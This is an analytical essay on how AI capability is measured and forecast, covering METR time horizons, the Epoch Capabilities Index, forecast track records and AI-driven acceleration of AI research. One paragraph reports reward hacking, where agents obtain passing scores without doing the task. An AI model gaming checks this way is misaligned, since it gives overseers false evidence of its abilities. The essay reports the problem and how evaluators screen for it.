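The people METR hires have about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times implied. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a capable newcomer a day and might take an experienced employee an hour or two.

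METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. When Kwa and colleagues applied the logistic method to the human participants, the participants' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half. This figure is probably too low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task.

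Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. This is a good reason to distrust the exact hours, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend. If every task took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the slope on a logarithmic chart would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, an error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

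Measured human times are scarcest for the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the suite, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths across the whole suite are experts' estimates instead of measured times.

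### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human timings. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

predicted score = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. A computer adjusts all the values of *θ*, *b* and *a* until the predicted scores match the actual ones as closely as possible.

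This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks. An older model scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one, so its ability is 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's. A newer model, tested only on the harder benchmark, scores 73%, so its ability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 20 points above the older model's ability. With real data these comparisons are less exact, because a model may be better at one subject than another.

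METR's formula is the same equation with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty. The main difference is that METR gets difficulty from how long tasks take people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the results of the models being compared. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch AI's approach can combine many more benchmarks, but the resulting number is harder to interpret than a length of time.

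The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the predictions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the estimated gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

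An extra point of capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^*a*. If *a* is 0.1, the odds rise by about 10.5%. For a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, this raises the score from 50% to 52.5%. For a model 30 points above that difficulty, the score rises only from 95.3% to 95.7%. The effect also differs between benchmarks, because each has its own value of *a*.

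### How the construction changes the slope

Version 1.1 of METR's task suite lowered the estimated horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The measured gap between the two models grew from 16-fold to 59-fold, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimates also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

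Time horizons based on real work can differ greatly from those based on test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. In the spring, METR had used its task suite to estimate a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and methods all differ, but a two-hour horizon would suggest that an agent can do much less research alone than a 12-hour horizon would. Success rates at OpenAI also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

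Most trend lines include only models that set a new record, which makes sense for tracking the best model available at each date. But a record can come from measurement error as well as from ability, so this selection favors models whose scores were too high by chance. If the errors are about equally large throughout, the selection mainly raises the whole line. If they are larger for recent models, as they are in METR's data, it also makes the line steeper. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with companies' main numbered releases instead of record-setters, and with daily values that give no extra weight to periods with many releases. Its broad conclusions did not change.

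Flaws in scoring can raise or lower the slope. Some agents get a passing score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If newer models are better at this and evaluators count the results as successes, progress looks faster than it is. A scoring program that rejects correct answers has the opposite effect. METR uses software and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. Most of the tasks it changed or removed for version 1.1 had confusing instructions, were easy to exploit or contained scoring errors.

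Benchmark writers also choose questions based on how existing models perform. Kwa and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, kept only questions that the best models of the time had failed. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so a later model could score higher without being more capable. METR avoided part of this problem by writing its shortest tasks without looking at how models performed on them. Developers have worked especially hard on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If new benchmarks also concentrate on these subjects, a general index increasingly measures ability in them, and the models trained for them rise faster on the index.

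### Whether the intervals mean anything

A more basic objection is that these scales can put models in order but can't say how far apart they are. If so, whether progress is "exponential" or "linear" depends on the choice of axis. The ECI equation shows why. Define a new ability score *Θ* = e^*θ* and a new difficulty score *B* = e^*b*. Then

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)) = *Θ*^*a* / (*Θ*^*a* + *B*^*a*)

Both scales predict the same benchmark results, so those results can't show which scale is the true one. If *θ* rises by one every year, *Θ* grows 2.7-fold a year, so progress is linear on the *θ* scale and exponential on the *Θ* scale. METR reports *h*, which corresponds to *Θ*, and Epoch AI reports *θ*, so an exponential rise in hours and a straight line in ECI points can describe the same progress.

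Even *θ* has equal intervals only if scores on every benchmark follow the logistic curve. With a different S-shaped curve, some distances between models would grow and others would shrink, though the models' ranking would hardly change.

Measuring ability in hours only partly solves the problem, because an extra hour may add more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and compared it with human completion times. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two minutes and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

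One possible reply is that a scale used only for prediction needs no true intervals, as long as it predicts results it was not fitted to. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that METR's clear trend across very different tasks suggests METR is measuring something real. It also notes that the time a task takes people cannot explain every difference in what models can do. Some tasks are quick for people and hard for AI, and others are the reverse.

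To test their curves' predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of similar problems, fitted the curves to about four-fifths of the families and predicted success on the rest. A curve with a flat stretch for medium-length tasks did better than a straight one on all 12 accuracy measures, although some of the differences were small compared with the margin of error. The time humans took was a useful predictor of AI success on the software tasks overall. For questions about videos, METR had found only a weak link between the two, so a time horizon means little there.

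The reply works for a forecast such as "agents will complete half of 40-hour tasks like these by a given date", which means the same thing on any axis. It does not support the claim that AI improved more this year than in all previous years combined. That claim would be true on a scale of hours if the horizon more than doubled this year, but false on a logarithmic scale unless earlier progress had been very small.

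### When the tasks run out

An ordinary benchmark saturates when scores bunch up near the maximum, as they did on MMLU. Time horizons have no maximum, so when METR's suite saturates, the estimates become erratic instead. The logistic fit needs some tasks that the agent usually fails, and without them it extends the curve beyond the data.

In the example above, one more success on the 16-hour tasks would raise the agent's horizon from about 70 minutes to 83. Suppose a stronger agent succeeds 10, 10, 9, 8 and 6 times out of 10 at the same five task lengths. Its success rate never falls to 50%, and the fitted curve gives a horizon of about 23 hours. One more success on the longest tasks would raise that to 39 hours, and two more to 93.

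Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was close to this situation. METR's interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. METR calculates such intervals by drawing thousands of random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and repeating the fit for each sample. This doesn't account for mistakes in the human times. Including uncertainty about those times widened the intervals by 14% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

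Each model's horizon is less certain than the trend across models. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimates for all the models, which moves the trend line up without changing its slope much. If the few longest tasks are unusually easy, the slope can change more, because only the newest models' estimates depend on them.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software industry, follows METR's rule of leaving models above that limit out of trend fits. This avoids the noisiest estimates but removes the newest models, so the fitted line can't show whether the trend has recently changed.

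Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite is saturated only at the 50% level. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would typically have an 80% horizon of about three or four hours, and the suite still has many tasks harder than that. The 80% horizon is therefore a better measure for the strongest models and closer to what an employer would need. Much higher levels are impractical. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 were impossible because of a scoring error, even a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time.

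Longer tasks would help at every level. The new tasks in version 1.1 reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and METR usually wants about four attempts per task. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to make one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate on longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again, which would make horizons shoot up with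 little real improvement, or rise steeply, which would make horizons stall while models kept getting better.

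## How extrapolations of AI capability have held up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR extrapolated this trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Progress since then has been much faster than the trend implied.

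### The seven-month trend

The best model METR had tested by then was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. The table shows what the horizon would be if it doubled every seven months from that release, alongside METR's later estimates.

| Model | Date | Horizon on the seven-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
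| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 8 hours | about 40 hours |

The last estimate comes from METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information, which put the horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. A trend of doubling every seven months would not have reached 40 hours until spring 2028. The comparison is rough because the update used new tasks, but METR's previous change of tasks moved individual estimates by at most 57%, far too little to explain the fivefold gap between the estimate and the trend.

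On METR's original tasks, four leading models from 2025 reached the predicted task lengths only one to three months early, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*. METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older. Lee warned in April that this apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact, which was reasonable given the wide interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate. The November update makes that explanation much less likely, because it includes longer tasks and the horizon has kept growing at the faster pace.

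Most of the error came from fitting one line to a period in which progress sped up. METR's January 2026 figures show how much the doubling time depends on which models are the earliest in the fit. The last column of the next table projects forward from Claude Opus 4.5, using the doubling time on the revised tasks. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates.

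| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 90 hours |

The middle forecast is close to the later estimate of about 40 hours, while the other two are off by a factor of about two, one too high and the other too low. Nobody could have known in January which starting year would give the best forecast. The fastest rate was also based on the fewest models. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR had suggested in 2025 that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported this.

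The same post predicted the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post argued that this boost would fade once such training used a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year.

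METR's confidence interval for the long-run doubling time was 162 to 223 days. Extrapolating at those rates from a time horizon of one hour in February 2025 gives 7 to 15 hours for November 2026, far below the outcome. The interval accounts for a different choice of tasks but not for a change in the rate of progress.

Farmer and Lafond's random walk would have given a much wider range. A seven-month doubling raises the log of the horizon by 1.19 a year. At that speed, their line relating volatility to speed gives a volatility of 0.92. If the forecast uses six past yearly changes and assumes independent shocks, the 95% range for November 2026 runs from half an hour to 120 hours. This range includes the outcome, but it also includes a fall in capability, so it would have been of little use to a planner. The calculation also applies a relationship from cost data to AI capability, which improved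 faster than any technology in that data.

### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also added open-ended tasks relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

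Reinforcement learning may explain the gap. A computer can check whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is right, so developers can automate a model's rewards over millions of attempts. They cannot easily do this when the task is choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take months to confirm.

Two such tasks are too few to show that judgement has stopped improving. If every model scores zero, there is also no trend to extrapolate, and the score could start rising as soon as one model produces a useful design. But a forecaster has no basis for applying the 3.6-month doubling time to this kind of work.

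### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight curves to past data and compared how well each predicted later results. It used four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the revised tasks
- an index of mathematical ability, which combined school competition problems with much harder research-level ones
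- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI built the last two indices with the same kind of equation as the ECI. In the formulas below, *y* is the score and *t* is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | *y* = *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | constant within each group |
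| Piecewise linear | one line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | can change once |
| Log-augmented linear | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* log *t*) | rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | rises, at a speed that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b* e^(*ct*) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
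| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

The time horizon is expressed here as a logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. An exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The hindcasts used an expanding window. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, with at least four or five observations, and predicted the later results. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods but chose predictions made six months in advance as the main test. To check whether the ranking of the best curve depended on a few points, it removed single observations, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and looked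 for a change in which curve ranked first.

Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each metric, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty has little effect on six-month forecasts, but over five years a straight line and a hyperbola give completely different results.

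A single straight line did best on WeirdML. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for as heavily. Another possible explanation is a lack of data, since the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not be general, because the three metrics that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics.

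The test is good evidence that a structural break occurred around the end of 2024, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so a forecaster in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second trend line to. Epoch AI chose to test the split after seeing what those models could do. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 also contains fewer than four separate six-month periods, so the many overlapping hindcasts amount to only a few independent tests.

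Epoch AI cannot say what caused the break either, because over the same few months developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computation on each answer and trained them to reason in writing. A forecaster who credits one of these changes and believes its gains are running out would predict a different rate of progress from one who credits another.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

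Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon at the time, about five hours. She explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, in Planned Obsolescence, that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster than the trend. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

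Weeks later, METR published its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, which was 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but the results on individual tasks impressed her. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She concluded that after ten more months of progress, agents would fail fewer than half of all 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

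Cotra also had a reason to expect growth to speed up. A team can usefully divide a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. If an agent can reliably do 80 hours of work, groups of agents might be able to handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. AI capability, measured by the time one person would need to do the same work, would then rise sharply even if the underlying ability grew steadily. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

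The outcome looks likely to fall between her two forecasts. METR's November figure of about 40 hours was at her original 80th percentile. Six more weeks of growth at the current pace would bring it to about 52 hours by the end of December, roughly twice her first median and half her second.

The revised forecast depended on both a high starting point and rapid growth. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February gives 96 hours by the end of December, while doubling every 131 days gives 68 hours. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to eight hours, which is well inside METR's interval, the same two rates give 64 and 45 hours. Cotra was right to react to the new evidence, but a single noisy measurement can change a forecast too much. The November figure also does not yet show that horizons have started to rise sharply as tasks become easier to divide.

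### An S-curve that bent too early

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau no less than exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found an inflection point, the curve's midpoint, at 6 June 2025.

METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The curve must level off at a little over three hours, because its midpoint is at half the ceiling. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours in December, but that model was not among the 15. The interval for that estimate was wide enough to leave some doubt about whether the model exceeded the ceiling. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 removed that doubt within weeks, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the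 ceiling.

The S-curve had fitted the earlier data very well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that they tested their curve only on the data used to fit it.

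They also proposed a more complex model, in which a base model's ability and its reasoning ability follow separate S-curves:

*h* = *γ*₁ × *base* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *reasoning*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and the constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the contribution of each part. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts were similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

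This version also failed, but it took longer. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point. This version multiplied two of them, so the horizon could rise at most fourfold after June 2026. The seven-month trend had reached about five hours by then, so the ceiling was roughly 20 hours. METR's November estimate was about twice that.

Ge and colleagues presented both curves to show how fragile the extrapolations were, not as rigorous forecasts, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their more useful argument is that a series of S-curves can look exponential for as long as new breakthroughs arrive in time. The failure of the predicted ceiling shows that progress had not run out by November 2026, but not whether reasoning methods improved for longer than the model allowed or a newer method took over. It therefore helps little in judging how long growth can last.

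### Benchmarks and real work

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark can mislead people about what AI does at work. In March 2025, METR noted that although AI models' time horizons were growing rapidly, the models could not reliably do the job of a remote executive assistant. Naam makes a similar objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data OpenAI and Google have published about their own research.

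Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Forecasters have used a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. This rule gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam says the gap has been growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

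The measures are not directly comparable, however, because they are based on the working times of different people. METR's task lengths are the times newcomers take, whereas the people who estimate times inside a company know its code and projects. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers, and dividing the gaps of 33 and 41 by that difference leaves a factor of about two to eight. Naam mentions a possible tenfold difference of this kind but treats the remaining gap as evidence against the forecasts.

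Scoring also differs, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic checks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks do not involve other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. These differences are reasons to expect shorter horizons at work, so correcting for the human times should not close the whole gap.

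Company data also have a selection problem. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the OpenAI data, reports the company's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved. If researchers hand over harder work each month, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. METR gives every model the same tasks, which makes its trend easier to interpret even though the tasks are less realistic.

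The apparent rate of progress on work tasks also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% to 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If we treat these tasks as roughly three and six hours long, a logistic curve through the two rates for each month gives the following horizons.

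| Success level | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, time horizons on OpenAI's own work grew faster than METR's original trend of doubling every seven months, but slower than its latest trend. At 80%, they hardly grew, which agrees with Naam. The 80% figures are less reliable because they come from extending the fitted curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. Still, they suggest that agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, perhaps because missing information and faulty tools cause failures at every length. An employer who needs dependable work has good reason to prefer the 80% figure.

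Different measures of AI capability have generally agreed more closely on the rate of improvement than on the level of capability. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a consistent error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly affected the doubling time. METR has found similar exponential trends in other subjects, although the horizons were very different. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also reports a good fit to a single exponential from June 2023 to February 2026, but it has no measured human times against which to check its estimates.

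The extrapolations did well as forecasts of METR's own benchmark. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's version of the ECI to derive an estimate, cited by Naam, of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. METR's November figure of about a work week is close to this. But 40 hours would be a poor estimate of how much of a researcher's week an agent can take over. Forecasting that requires success rates from the workplace in question, broken down by type of task.

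### When AI speeds up AI research

In a random walk with drift, the average rate of progress does not depend on how advanced the technology already is. This is a natural assumption for solar panels, which are not used to design better solar panels. But AI models now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so a better model could make the next one arrive sooner.

METR examined this possibility in a second November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

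The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's previous published estimate was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also be explained by one model making a large jump while the rate otherwise stayed the same. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

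The interval excludes a constant rate. But if somebody chose October 2025 because the line bends there, the interval is too narrow, just as a break test needs a higher threshold when the researcher picks the date from the chart. METR also warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where models have improved most.

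The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. It also considered other explanations, which Rodriguez lists in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

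Readers cannot check that attribution, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company equally. Naam offers two other explanations for the acceleration: Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

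Measures that cover more than one company show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the ECI, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 20% faster than the 131 days it estimated in January for models since 2023. Both comparisons mix different periods and methods, but neither suggests that the overall pace of frontier progress has doubled.

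METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. A forecast depends more on how the rate of progress changes after that than on its exact value now. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring as much improvement as four years did before. They will bring two years' worth if progress falls back to the old rate, and nearly nine years' worth if better models keep doubling the rate every year. One year of faster progress is too short a record to tell these cases apart.
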